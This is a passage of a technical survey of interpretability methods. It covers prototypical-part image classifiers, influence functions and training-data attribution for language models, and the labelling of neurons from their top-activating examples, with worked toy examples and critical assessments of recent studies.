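When a ProtoPNet heatmap spreads over much of a bird, it is unclear whether the prototype covers that area or the heatmap method is imprecise. *ProtoMask* (2025) first uses a segmentation model to isolate a part such as the head, which limits how misleading an imprecise heatmap can be.

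*Keeping Parts Honest* goes furthest, with a design that stops information leaking between parts. To test it, the researchers replaced one part of an image with the same part from an image of another class. On detailed classification tasks, the new part's contribution pointed to the class it came from in 57–80% of cases and to the original image's class in at most 0.5%. The other parts' contributions changed by no more than 0.044. Replacing a goldfinch's head with a siskin's would therefore change the head's contribution but barely affect the wing's, as a reader would expect.

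### Redundant and inconsistent prototypes

Even a correctly located prototype may duplicate another. According to *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026), prototypes tend to gather on the single most distinctive region unless something prevents it. If all three goldfinch prototypes had settled on the red face, each with a similarity of 2.40, the total would be 7.20. The explanation would appear to contain three pieces of evidence, but the network would have counted one piece three times. Many later methods add loss terms to keep prototypes apart. The paper argues that these penalties don't solve the problem. Its method instead changes the geometry of the space in which the network represents patches.

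An inconsistent prototype matches different parts in different photographs, such as the head in some and the wing in others, so no single name fits it. Consistency is usually measured by purity, the share of a prototype's best-matching patches that show its most common part. If eight of the top ten patches show the head, purity is 0.8.

Average purity on CUB, a standard dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, was 0.44 for ProtoPNet and 0.35 for ProtoPool, which shares prototypes between classes. PIP-Net reached 0.92. Its network assigns each patch mostly to one of many channels instead of using explicit prototype vectors. Training uses two altered versions of the same patch and rewards the network for assigning both to the same channel.

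PIP-Net's advantage also depends on its design, which normally uses a finer grid of 28 by 28 patches and retrains the underlying network. When Janusz and colleagues used a 7 by 7 grid and kept most of the network frozen, PIP-Net's purity fell to 0.35, below ProtoQuant's 0.47. PIP-Net also skips projection, so its prototypes may not correspond to any real training patch.

### A comparison under equal conditions

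Schlinge and colleagues trained ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on four datasets with the same underlying network, ResNet-50, and the same 7-by-7 grid. They also tested a pruned ProtoPNet, without the prototypes that seemed to respond to background. They scored the networks on 22 measures of explanation quality. An active prototype here is one whose similarity is more than a tenth of the highest in that photograph. The results on CUB include:

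| Network | Accuracy | Prototypes in use | Active per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 2,000 | 1,348 |
| ProtoPNet, pruned | 69.1% | 1,892 | 1,262 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 205 | 168 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0% | 858 | 68 |

About 99.3% of ProtoPNet's final weights were zero, which left around 14 prototypes with nonzero weights per species. Most of the 1,348 active prototypes therefore had no effect on the winning class's score, so an explanation that shows only five omits less evidence than that total suggests. A short list of the best matches would still leave out some of the evidence, including evidence against the label, because about three of the 14 prototypes had negative weights.

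Pruning lowered the network's accuracy by about one percentage point, and Schlinge and colleagues conclude from this that the background prototypes mattered to the classification. The drop is weak evidence, because it is within the variation between training runs and pruning slightly raised accuracy on one of the other datasets.

The differences between designs are clearer. ProtoPNet's prototypes for the same photograph tended to match nearby locations and had similar vectors, which fits the complaint about redundancy. PIP-Net's prototypes were almost perfectly separated by location and were the least affected by noise and small changes in colour. But they overlapped more with the background than ProtoPNet's did, so consistent and distinct prototypes can still respond to what surrounds the object.

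These networks were less accurate than in their original papers. Schlinge and colleagues expected this because they had changed the training. They wanted to find out whether the explanations stay good under less favourable conditions.

### People rating prototypes

Purity requires someone to have labelled the parts of the bird. Researchers can also ask people whether a prototype makes sense to them.

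In *DisParQ*, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) showed 120 participants prototypes from three methods. The participants rated how consistently each prototype captured the same part, then chose which of four regions in a new image matched it. They chose correctly 69% of the time for DisParQ, 60% for PIP-Net and 53% for CFM, a method that names its concepts with words. Guessing would give 25%. They also rated DisParQ's prototypes as the most consistent.

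DisParQ learns 1,024 prototypes from DINOv2, a vision network trained without labels. It allows at most 16 of them in one image and assigns each patch to exactly one. A separate code, the attribute, records how a particular instance of a part looks, such as what kind of wheel a car has. A small transformer then combines everything into a description of the image, which a classifier uses to choose a label.

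This design makes the parts easier to recognise, but the score is no longer a simple sum as it is in ProtoPNet. To measure a part's importance, Pardyl and colleagues remove it and run the model again on the rest. In their examples, the four most important parts accounted for 56–100% of the total drop in the score from removing parts one at a time. Leaving out the attributes lowered accuracy by 12.2 percentage points, so someone who correctly recognises "wheel" may still miss the detail that decided the label.

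### Splitting and removing prototypes

People who recognise a bad prototype may be able to fix it. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) lets users split prototypes that mix two concepts. The user sorts a prototype's patches into "Concept A", "Concept B" and "Something Else". The method then copies the prototype and trains the original on one concept's patches and the copy on the other's, keeping the rest of the network fixed until the two prototypes are separated. Because the channels compete for each patch, strengthening one prototype weakens the other.

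They tested this with 54 participants, 18 for each of three datasets (birds, cars and pets). Each group saw the ten prototypes that an algorithm had picked as the most inconsistent. On birds, participants agreed that 91.7% were inconsistent and rated 88.3% of the split ones as improved. The figures for pets were lower (70.6% and 80.4%), and participants agreed with each other on how to sort the patches only half the time. Michalski and colleagues suggest that some pet prototypes mixed more than two concepts.

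The ratings may be inflated, because participants had just done the sorting themselves and were asked directly whether the result was better. Purity is a more independent measure. When the algorithm split the ten bird prototypes automatically, their purity rose from 0.84 to 0.90 and accuracy stayed at 84.3%. However, accuracy declined with many more splits on a set of artificial birds.

Removing a prototype is harder than it looks, because the other weights were chosen on the assumption that it would be there. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, solve this by working with many good models at once. A Rashomon set is the set of all models of some kind whose loss is close to the best possible. They keep the convolutional layers and prototypes fixed and vary only the final weights, w. Near the best weights, w*, the loss is approximately

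L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

where H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. All the weights with a loss below a chosen limit form an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. To remove a prototype, the method looks for a point in this ellipsoid where the prototype's weight is zero. If there is none, the user gets a warning that the prototype can't go without a serious loss of accuracy.

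Suppose two prototypes each have a best weight of 1, and the loss exceeds its minimum by (w1 + w2 − 2)² + 0.1(w1 − w2)². This excess may be at most 0.5. Setting w1 to zero and leaving w2 at 1 raises the loss by 1.1, which is over the limit. But if w2 also rises to 1.82, the increase is only about 0.36, so the first prototype can be removed.

To test the method on people, Donnelly and colleagues added coloured squares to the training photographs of 100 bird species, with a different colour for each species. The network learned to use the squares. They asked 31 participants to remove every prototype that focused entirely on one, and compared four ways of carrying out the removals:

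| Method | Computing time | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Rashomon set | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 |
| Set the weights to zero | Almost none | −6.4 |
| Set them to zero and retrain the last layer | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 |
| ProtoPDebug, which retrains the network | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 |

Participants removed about 81 prototypes on average and took 34 minutes in total. Using the Rashomon set was much faster than using ProtoPDebug, and ProtoPDebug's accuracy also varied widely between participants' selections. The Rashomon set has a smaller advantage over retraining the last layer, but it ensures that removed prototypes have no weight, which retraining may not do.

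A network with no prototype for the squares may still respond to them. The convolutional layers haven't changed, and the misalignment tests show that pixels outside a highlighted patch can affect the patch's similarity to a prototype, so an orange square could still raise the score of a nearby wing prototype. The study measured accuracy and whether the removals lasted, which doesn't show whether this happens.

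The method also found a problem in a classifier of skin lesions. Of its 21 prototypes, ten either responded to skin outside the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Donnelly and colleagues removed nine of these, and accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. The method indicated that the tenth shouldn't be removed. When they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%. The classifier had relied heavily on a prototype that seemed medically irrelevant, a fault that editing the final weights couldn't fix.

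Such studies measure whether people can recognise and repair prototypes, not whether prototypes help them judge a prediction.

### Accuracy compared with ordinary networks

Chen and colleagues claimed that ProtoPNet was about as accurate as an ordinary network of the same kind. Later comparisons mostly show slightly lower accuracy for prototype networks. On CUB, an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 84.5% in Janusz and colleagues' comparison, while Michalski and colleagues list ProtoPNet at 79.2% and PIP-Net at 82.0%, both built on ResNet-50. They list ProtoPool at 85.5%, above the ordinary network, but it scored only 67.3% under Schlinge and colleagues' conditions, so differences in training can matter more than the choice of prototype method.

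The loss of accuracy used to be larger on ImageNet, a much broader dataset with 1,000 classes. With ResNet-50, InfoDisent scored 67.8% and ProtoQuant 77.9%, compared with 80.9% for the ordinary network. With ConvNeXt-Large, a large convolutional network, both came within 1.4 percentage points of the ordinary version. DisParQ scored 83.2%, compared with 83.4% for DINOv2 itself.

An accurate network can still require a long explanation. ProtoQuant reached 87.8% accuracy on CUB when each class could use the whole codebook, but limiting each class to its ten most important prototypes reduced accuracy to 67.2%. Further training with this limit raised it to 86.1%. A list of ten prototypes can therefore describe almost everything the retrained network uses for a class, but would omit much of what made the original network accurate.

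## Finding the training examples that changed a prediction

To find out which training photographs made the network label the birdwatcher's photograph a goldfinch, one would have to work out what the output would have been if a particular photograph had been missing from the training data. Nearest neighbours and prototypes only show what the network treats as similar to the birdwatcher's photograph.

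The most direct way to test whether a training photograph changed a prediction is leave-one-out retraining, which means removing the photograph, training the network again and comparing the two outputs. Testing every example in a dataset of a million photographs this way would take a million training runs. Influence functions, an older tool from statistics, estimate the effect of removing an example from a single trained model. Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017).

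### The influence function

Training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss over n examples. Suppose one example, z, gets a little extra weight, ε:

θ(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/n) · Σ_i L(z_i, θ) + ε · L(z, θ)

If ε is 0, this is ordinary training. If ε is −1/n, the extra term cancels z's own term in the average, which is the same as removing z. At the minimum, all the slopes are zero:

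(1/n) · Σ_i ∇L(z_i, θ(ε)) + ε · ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ) = 0

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ)

H is the Hessian, a table of how fast each slope of the average loss changes as each weight moves. Multiplying dθ/dε by −1/n gives the estimated change in the weights when z is removed. For a query q, the chain rule turns this into an estimated change in the query's loss:

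change in L(q) ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(q, θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ)

If the result is positive, removing z would make the model worse at the query, so z helped. A negative result means z hurt performance on the query. Some papers use the opposite sign. L(q) can also be replaced by any other number that varies smoothly with the weights, such as the activation of an internal component.

Consider a model with one weight that predicts the same number for every input. If the training values are 1, 2 and 6 and the loss is squared error, the best fit is their mean, 3. For the value 6, the slope of the loss is 2·(3 − 6) = −6 and the Hessian is 2, so dθ/dε = 3. Multiplying by −1/3 gives an estimated change of −1 when 6 is removed, which would move the fit from 3 to 2. The actual fit without 6 is 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2.

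Now take a query whose correct value is 2, for which the model's squared error is 1:

| Value removed | Estimated fit | Actual fit | Estimated change in query loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.67 | 4 | +1.33 | +3 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 3.5 | +0.67 | +1.25 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.5 | −2 | −0.75 |

Training example 2 is nearest to the query, but example 6 has the largest effect on the prediction, both estimated and actual. A nearest-neighbour explanation would miss example 6.

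The estimate is less accurate for the loss, shown in the last two columns. It again ranks 6 as the most important example, but removing 1 actually has four times the effect. It also gives a loss of −1, which is impossible for a squared error. The influence function follows a straight line from the current weights, and the squared error curves away from it.

These errors are large because one example is a third of the data. In this model, with n examples, the actual shift in the fit is always n/(n − 1) times the estimated shift. This ratio is 1.5 for three examples and practically 1 for a million.

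### Approximations for large models

A small language model has around 10⁸ weights, so its Hessian would have about 10¹⁶ entries. Koh and Liang avoided constructing the full matrix by computing only its products with vectors. They used the resulting estimates to debug models and find errors in datasets. Later methods make rougher approximations to save more computing time. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) describes several of them as different replacements for the Hessian.

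The simplest method is gradient similarity, which leaves H out and compares the query's gradient with the example's. Leaving H out can change the ranking. Suppose a model has two weights, with curvatures of 4 and 1, and the query's gradient is (1, 1). Example A has the gradient (2, 0) and example B has (0, 1). Without H, A scores 2 and B scores 1. With H, A's score falls to 2/4 = 0.5 and B's stays at 1. The loss on the other examples rises steeply when the first weight moves, so removing A changes that weight less than you would expect from A's gradient alone.

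TracIn estimates how much a training example lowered the loss on a query by summing over the training steps that used the example. For each step, it multiplies the learning rate by the dot product of the example's gradient and the query's. If the learning rate is 0.1 and the example was used in only two steps, with dot products of 3 and 1, the estimate is 0.4. In practice, researchers use a few saved checkpoints, or only the last one, instead of every step.

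TRAK and TrackStar first compress each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix, which roughly preserves dot products. They then estimate the curvature from products of the compressed gradients. TrackStar also reduces the weight of directions that dominate the queries' gradients. For example, if every query has the form "The capital of … is", much of each gradient may reflect this shared wording rather than which capital is correct.

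K-FAC approximates the real curvature more closely. It treats each layer separately and assumes that the layer's inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the Hessian has 10¹² entries. K-FAC replaces that block with two matrices of a million entries each. EK-FAC makes another pass over the data to correct the size of the curvature in each direction, but this correction made little difference in Sindlinger and colleagues' tests.

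Another group of methods doesn't assume that training reached a minimum. They follow, or "unroll", the steps of the training run. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, give the basic formula for removing z from step s only:

change in L(q) ≈ η_s · ∇L(q, θ_T)ᵀ · (I − η_{T−1}·H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{s+1}·H_{s+1}) · ∇L(z, θ_s)

Here η is the learning rate at each step and T is the end of training. The factors in brackets show how later steps change the effect of the removal. With one weight, a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, each later step multiplies the effect by 0.8, so about 11% is left after ten steps. TracIn leaves these factors out, so it weights early and late steps equally if their other terms are the same.

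The formula assumes plain gradient descent, while most current models use AdamW, an optimiser that averages past gradients and scales the step for each weight separately. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and compared both versions with retraining. For GPT-2, the rank correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.73 at the highest learning rate they tried. For Llama 3.2-1B, it rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest. At higher learning rates, each step changes the weights more, so the straight-line approximation has larger errors, which accumulate over the rest of training. Matching the formula to the optimiser therefore improves the estimates a lot, but they are still inaccurate for some models at ordinary learning rates.

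### Unfinished training, random seeds and groups

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Training usually stops before that point, and the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. A flat direction has a curvature of zero, which can't be inverted. The usual fix, damping, adds a small number to every curvature, but this can change the result a lot. For example, dividing a gradient of 1 by a curvature of 0.01 gives 100, but adding 0.1 to the curvature first reduces the result to about 9.

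Bae and colleagues argued in 2022 that the repaired formula no longer estimates the effect of leaving an example out. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) explain in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* that influence functions agreed better with the effect of removing an example while penalising the model for departing from its original predictions. They consider this suitable for explaining a single output, because the explanation only applies while the model still gives that output. But the penalty suppresses the kind of change that matters to someone who wants to know whether the model would have labelled the goldfinch a siskin without a certain photograph.

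Even retraining may not give a clear answer, because two training runs on the same data with different random seeds produce different models. If removing one photograph changes the goldfinch score by 0.01, and changing the seed typically changes it by 0.1, detecting the photograph's effect would take hundreds of runs. Sindlinger and colleagues cite this sensitivity to the seed as a reason to doubt that methods should aim to estimate leave-one-out effects, however accurate the estimates are.

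Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, point out that removing a group of examples can change the weights a lot, which makes the straight-line estimate inaccurate. In the one-weight model, the actual shift from removing k of n examples is n/(n − k) times the estimated shift, so it is twice the estimate when half the data is removed. Basu and colleagues added the next term of the expansion. When the example 6 is removed from the toy model, this term changes the estimate from 2 to 1.67, closer to the true value of 1.5. On linear models, their second-order estimates correlated better with the real effects of removing groups.

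Even with exact retraining, removing examples one at a time can miss the influence of redundant ones. If the training data contain ten near-identical photographs of a goldfinch on a thistle, removing any one of them may change nothing, while removing all ten changes the label. Each photograph then has a leave-one-out effect near zero, although the group explains the prediction.

### Outliers and examples learned too well

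Another common complaint is that influence functions tend to favour the same few examples with large gradients whatever the query is, as they did in Hanawa and colleagues' tests. These examples are often outliers or mislabelled. Their scores can be correct, as with the value 6, which shifts every prediction of the toy model. But an example that influences every prediction does little to explain why this photograph got its label.

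One remedy is to scale all the gradients to the same length. In the one-weight model, this makes every score either 1 or −1, which removes all differences in size. In language models, it favours very short texts. Sindlinger and colleagues found that fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." ranked highly for questions about facts, probably because a single name makes up so much of the text.

The opposite problem affects examples that the model has learned well. For a word that the model predicts with probability p, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss contains the factor 1 − p. When p reaches 0.99, this factor is only 0.01. A sentence that taught the model a fact may therefore have almost no measurable influence by the end of training.

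Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested a simple correction. They computed the gradients from a different loss, the negative log-odds:

L = −log(p / (1 − p))

Its gradient points in the same direction as the cross-entropy gradient but lacks the factor 1 − p. They also scored each word of a document separately and averaged only the highest scores, because the words that state a fact may be a small part of the text.

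### Tracing invented facts

Yu and colleagues taught a language model, Qwen3.5-4B, made-up facts so that they would know which training documents a method should find. In one task, the documents described functions that always return the same value, and the questions had a form that none of these documents used. In another, the documents gave rules for sending objects to different queues. For a fact stated in N documents, they measured recall, the share of those documents that were among a method's N highest-ranked.

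With one document per function, TRAK had a recall of about 0.9 and EK-FAC 0.70. With 50 differently worded documents per function, TRAK's recall fell below 0.1 and EK-FAC's to 0.45. Documents about irrelevant functions, phrased like the questions, reduced TRAK's recall to zero. On the queue rules, no gradient-based method exceeded 0.32. BM25, a standard search formula that scores shared words and gives rare ones more weight, did well throughout, though its task was easy because each function had a unique name.

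The two corrections made a large difference. In one setting with irrelevant documents, plain gradient similarity had a recall of 0.01. Averaging only the ten highest-scoring words raised it to 0.30, changing the loss raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Across all settings, the two changes together gained an average of 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

Recall measures whether a method finds the documents that state a fact, and these may differ from the documents whose removal would change the answer. Yu and colleagues therefore also used an existing set of real facts, removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained the model. With the usual scores, the largest removals lowered accuracy on those facts by 8% for TRAK and 30% for EK-FAC. The drop was 40% when TRAK used the log-odds loss and 46% when EK-FAC used both corrections. Keeping only the top words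 mattered little here, so the evidence was probably less concentrated than in the invented documents. All the questions had one-token answers, so it's unclear how well the corrections work for longer ones.

### Training with and without the evidence

Sindlinger and colleagues asked a similar question about language models trained from scratch. They filtered the training data to remove every sentence they could find with a certain property. They trained one model on all the data and another on the filtered data, then kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong. For these questions, the removed sentences should be among the most influential.

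The models had the design of GPT-2 and trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. Four of the properties were grammatical:

- reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself" rather than "herself"
- words such as "anymore" that need a negation
- the quantifiers that can follow "there are", as in "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars"
- word order in questions, as in "Which girls ran?"

The others were facts that link two names, such as Warsaw and Poland. For each fact, the researchers removed the sentences that contained both names, and those that contained only one if that name was fairly rare.

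They compared gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC with BM25. To isolate the property, they subtracted each training sentence's influence on the wrong version of a test sentence from its influence on the right version. A sentence about boys in general should then lose most of its score, while one with "himself" keeps it. The table gives accuracy for the largest models and the best share of target sentences in the top ten for any of the three influence methods:

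| Property | Accuracy, all data | Accuracy, filtered data | Target sentences in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are" quantifiers | 98.1% | 91.3% | up to 86% |
| Words that need negation | 86.0% | 54.0% | up to 51% |
| Question word order | 58.7% | 44.5% | up to 51% |
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | up to 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | up to 26% |

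Of the three influence methods, K-FAC was the best on grammar and TrackStar was the best on facts, with K-FAC close behind. Gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. BM25 found reflexives perfectly and equalled the best influence method on question word order, but did worse on everything else. Its result on facts was partly due to the subtraction. If the two versions are "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", the shared words cancel and only the country names count. BM25 did much better when the researchers ranked sentences by the correct version alone.

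This affects the influence methods too, because someone explaining a real output usually has no matching wrong sentence to subtract. Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave fairly similar results for facts, "there are", and question word order, but the subtraction was essential for reflexives and negation.

Many of the other high-ranking sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it may help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself". For Wikipedia facts, 66% of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both. A model could learn part of an answer from single names, for instance that Paris is a common answer to questions about capitals.

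These explanations are reasonable, but Sindlinger and colleagues didn't remove the indirect sentences and retrain, so it's unknown whether those sentences helped. The experiment shows that the target sentences mattered as a group, but not whether each one did. The results for facts also come from a small part of the test, since one model had learned the fact and the other hadn't for only 52 Common Corpus facts and 261 Wikipedia facts. With one random seed per model, some of those differences may be due to chance.

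### Choosing a few examples to show

A ranking of a million documents is too long to read, so most systems show only the top five or ten. These may include outliers or several near copies of one text.

Schoenegger and Roth tested such choices without retraining. They mixed the gradients of the chosen examples to get as close as possible to the query's gradient, using nonnegative weights that added up to 1. Their score is the ratio of the squared length of the query's gradient to the squared error of the mixture, in decibels. A score of 0 means the mixture is no better than a vector of zeros, and a score of −20 means the squared error is 100 times the squared length of the query's gradient.

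In one study, researchers fine-tuned three language models with up to about a billion parameters, then chose ten training examples for each of 1,000 queries. DataInf, which approximates influence functions, and LESS, which compares gradients, gave similar results. With both methods, the most influential examples scored between −22 and −23, random examples scored −2.6, and the least influential examples scored −0.1. The ten examples ranked highest by BM25 scored 22.

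The poor result for influential examples comes partly from the score, which requires the weights to add up to 1. This penalises long gradients, which influential examples often have. Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 0) and the only chosen example has the gradient (10, 10). Its weight must be 1, so the squared error is 9² + 10² = 181 and the score is about −23, even though the two gradients point in fairly similar directions. An unrelated example with the gradient (0, 0.1) scores almost 0. Schoenegger and Roth offer another explanation, that removing the least influential examples is the least likely to change the model's prediction. That may be true, but it doesn't make those examples informative.

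To avoid near copies, Schoenegger and Roth also tried a method that balances influence with coverage. It starts from the 100 most influential examples and picks them one at a time. At each step, it chooses the example with the highest value of

(gain in coverage + 1)^λ / cost^(1−λ)

An example's gain is large if it resembles candidates that the examples already chosen don't yet represent. Its cost is lower if it is more influential, and λ sets the balance between gain and cost. Suppose that, after one example has been chosen, a near copy of it has a gain of 0 and a cost of 2, while a different example has a gain of 1 and a cost of 3. With λ = 0, only influence counts, and the copy scores higher, at 0.5 against 0.33. With λ = 0.5, the different example scores higher, at 0.82 against 0.71.

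This method raised the scores for DataInf and LESS to around −20, which is better than simply taking the top ten but still far worse than choosing at random. It raised the score for BM25's ranking from 22 to as much as 30.

The improvement for DataInf and LESS may not mean much. Schoenegger and Roth checked the score by training each model for one more step on the chosen examples and measuring whether its original answer became more likely. Among selections that scored above 0, higher scores went with larger increases (a correlation of 0.58). Below 0, the two were essentially unrelated, so a change from −22 to −20 is not evidence of a better explanation. The results for BM25 are more convincing, although it selects examples by shared words, which don't establish that an example affected the original training. The study also didn't test whether any of these selections helped people understand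 the model better.

### Different methods, different examples

Explanations by influential examples are harder to trust when different methods find different examples. Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods on seven models and five tasks in another 2026 paper, *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. The methods belonged to four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, a separate model's text embeddings, or shared words. Methods in the same family generally agreed more than methods in different families, whose rankings had little in common. Someone who wanted to blame or clear a particular document could therefore look for a method that gave the answer they wanted.

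Even among gradient-based methods, rankings with and without the Hessian had a negligible correlation on average. Schoenegger and Roth argue that such methods still agree on which of two documents matters more, because one method's scores predicted well which document the other ranked higher. But their test fits a separate weight for each query, and this weight can be negative, so two methods that rank every pair in opposite orders would pass perfectly. High predictability with almost no average correlation may therefore mean that the methods agree on some queries and rank documents in opposite orders on others.

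The families also detected different kinds of similarity. Methods based on shared words often matched repeated instructions in the prompts. Gradients and embeddings more often grouped examples that called for similar behaviour, such as refusing a request or admitting that information was missing, even when their topics were unrelated.

### Deleting or rewriting influential examples

If influence scores are right, deleting or repeating highly ranked examples should change the model in the predicted direction. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a model's tendency to decline questions that have no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning data of four language models with one to seven billion parameters. They took 2.5% of the examples from either end of the ranking, deleted them or doubled their weight, and retrained from the same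 starting model with the data in the same order.

The effects were weak and inconsistent, and some went in the wrong direction. Trying other weights didn't produce the expected pattern either. Influence functions did badly on this test, which directly measures what they are supposed to predict, at least for groups of examples.

Luo and colleagues then kept the questions in the same examples but rewrote the answers. Replacing the answers with refusals made the models decline more unanswerable questions, and replacing them with attempts to answer made the models decline fewer. Rewriting random examples generally had a smaller effect. The examples selected by influence included many questions that were hard or impossible to answer, such as a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, so the ranking did help locate relevant data to change.

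However, a rewritten answer has a new gradient, so a successful rewrite doesn't confirm the original influence estimate, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. Choosing relevant examples also wasn't always necessary. In a second experiment, on refusing harmful requests, the unmodified OLMo2-7B scored 0.792 on one benchmark. Rewriting supposedly helpful examples to weaken refusals reduced this to 0.334, but rewriting random ones reduced it to 0.346. Selection mattered more when the rewrites were meant to strengthen refusals. Rewriting the supposedly helpful examples then raised the score to 0.880, compared with 0.795 for random ones, but also made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

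Deleting examples had a much clearer effect in Yu and colleagues' retraining test. This may be because a specific fact may depend on a limited number of documents, while a model can learn to decline a question from thousands of examples and from training before the fine-tuning. If so, removing a few influential examples leaves many others that teach the same behaviour.

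## Using examples to say what a component means

Influence functions usually start from an output whose meaning is already clear, such as the label "goldfinch". A network's components have no names, so people have to name them from examples. If a name is wrong, the explanation is wrong too, even if every number in it is correct.

### From examples to a scored label

Labelling a component usually takes three steps:

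1. Researchers run the network on a large dataset and collect the component's top-activating examples, the inputs on which it is most active.
2. A person or a language model looks for what these examples share and writes a short label.
3. Another language model, the scorer, reads the label and predicts the component's activity on new text. The better its predictions, the higher the label's score.

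Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated this procedure in 2023, using GPT-4 to label neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL. They scored the labels by simulation. As *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) defines simulation, the scorer rates from 1 to 10 how active the component should be on each token, and the score is the correlation between these ratings and the real activations. Labels can also be scored by detection, where the scorer only has to identify which passages activate the component, or by fuzzing, where it judges whether marked tokens in a passage fit the label.

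Detection and fuzzing are at least five times cheaper than simulation, according to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). They also agreed with human scores about as well as simulation did, with rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), handling 1.5 million features this way costs about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods that used closed models.

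### Strong and weak activations

Suppose a component of the bird classifier has these activations on nine photographs:

| Photograph | Activation |
|---|---|
| Goldfinch in flight | 10 |
| Goldfinch on a thistle | 9 |
| Goldfinch at a feeder | 8 |
| Wasp | 4 |
| Yellow and black road sign | 3 |
| Yellow taxi with black trim | 2 |
| Lemon | 0 |
| Crow | 0 |
| Sparrow | 0 |

All six photographs that activate the component fit "yellow next to black", and the lemon and the crow suggest that neither colour alone is enough. Someone who saw only the top three photographs would probably label the component "goldfinch wing".

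To score these labels by detection, we count a photograph as active if its activation is above zero. "Goldfinch wing" picks out three of the six active photographs and excludes all three inactive ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two groups, is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. "Yellow next to black" scores 1. If the test had included only the three photographs with the highest activations and the inactive ones, both labels would have scored 1.

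Simulation reverses the ranking. If the scorer predicts 10 wherever a label fits and 0 elsewhere, the correlation with the real activations is 0.93 for "goldfinch wing" and only 0.74 for "yellow next to black", because the strongest activations affect the correlation most. Predicting 10 for goldfinches and 3 for other yellow and black things raises the correlation to 0.98. Both short labels are incomplete because the component responds to yellow next to black in general, but much more strongly to goldfinches.

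Labels for real neurons have similar gaps. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) lists a neuron labelled "days of the week" that was active in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday. It was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

### One neuron on several datasets

The choice of dataset can change a label too. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an early transformer language model, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. When they used questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer asked about the meaning of songs. With Wikipedia passages, its top examples began with dates, such as "On 15 September 1940". With novels, its top examples described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

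To find out whether this was typical, Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences from four datasets. The annotators didn't know whether a set contained top-activating examples or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences. On average, each neuron had about 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

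A clear pattern in the top examples is weak evidence that a component has its own meaning, because random directions had patterns just as often. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that this happens because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to come from one cluster and share a topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region of activation space, so the top sentences from a new dataset come from a different cluster. The annotators also differed, and the most generous found almost three times as many patterns per direction as the strictest.

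Some of the disagreement may also come from comparing strong activations with weak ones. In 62% of the comparisons between two datasets, one dataset's top ten activations were all weaker than any of the other's top ten.

Consistent meanings exist but are rare. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This was true of 23–30% of neuron-word pairs within a single dataset, but only about 1.6% of pairs changed in the same direction in all four datasets.

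*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) reduces the risk of this illusion by using a varied collection of text, so that each neuron's top examples come from at least two sources. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron is most active in only one kind of text.

### Photographs and synthetic images

Researchers can also generate an image for a component by repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the component's activation. Such an image, called a feature visualisation, doesn't depend on what a dataset contains. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether these images help people more than top-activating photographs do.

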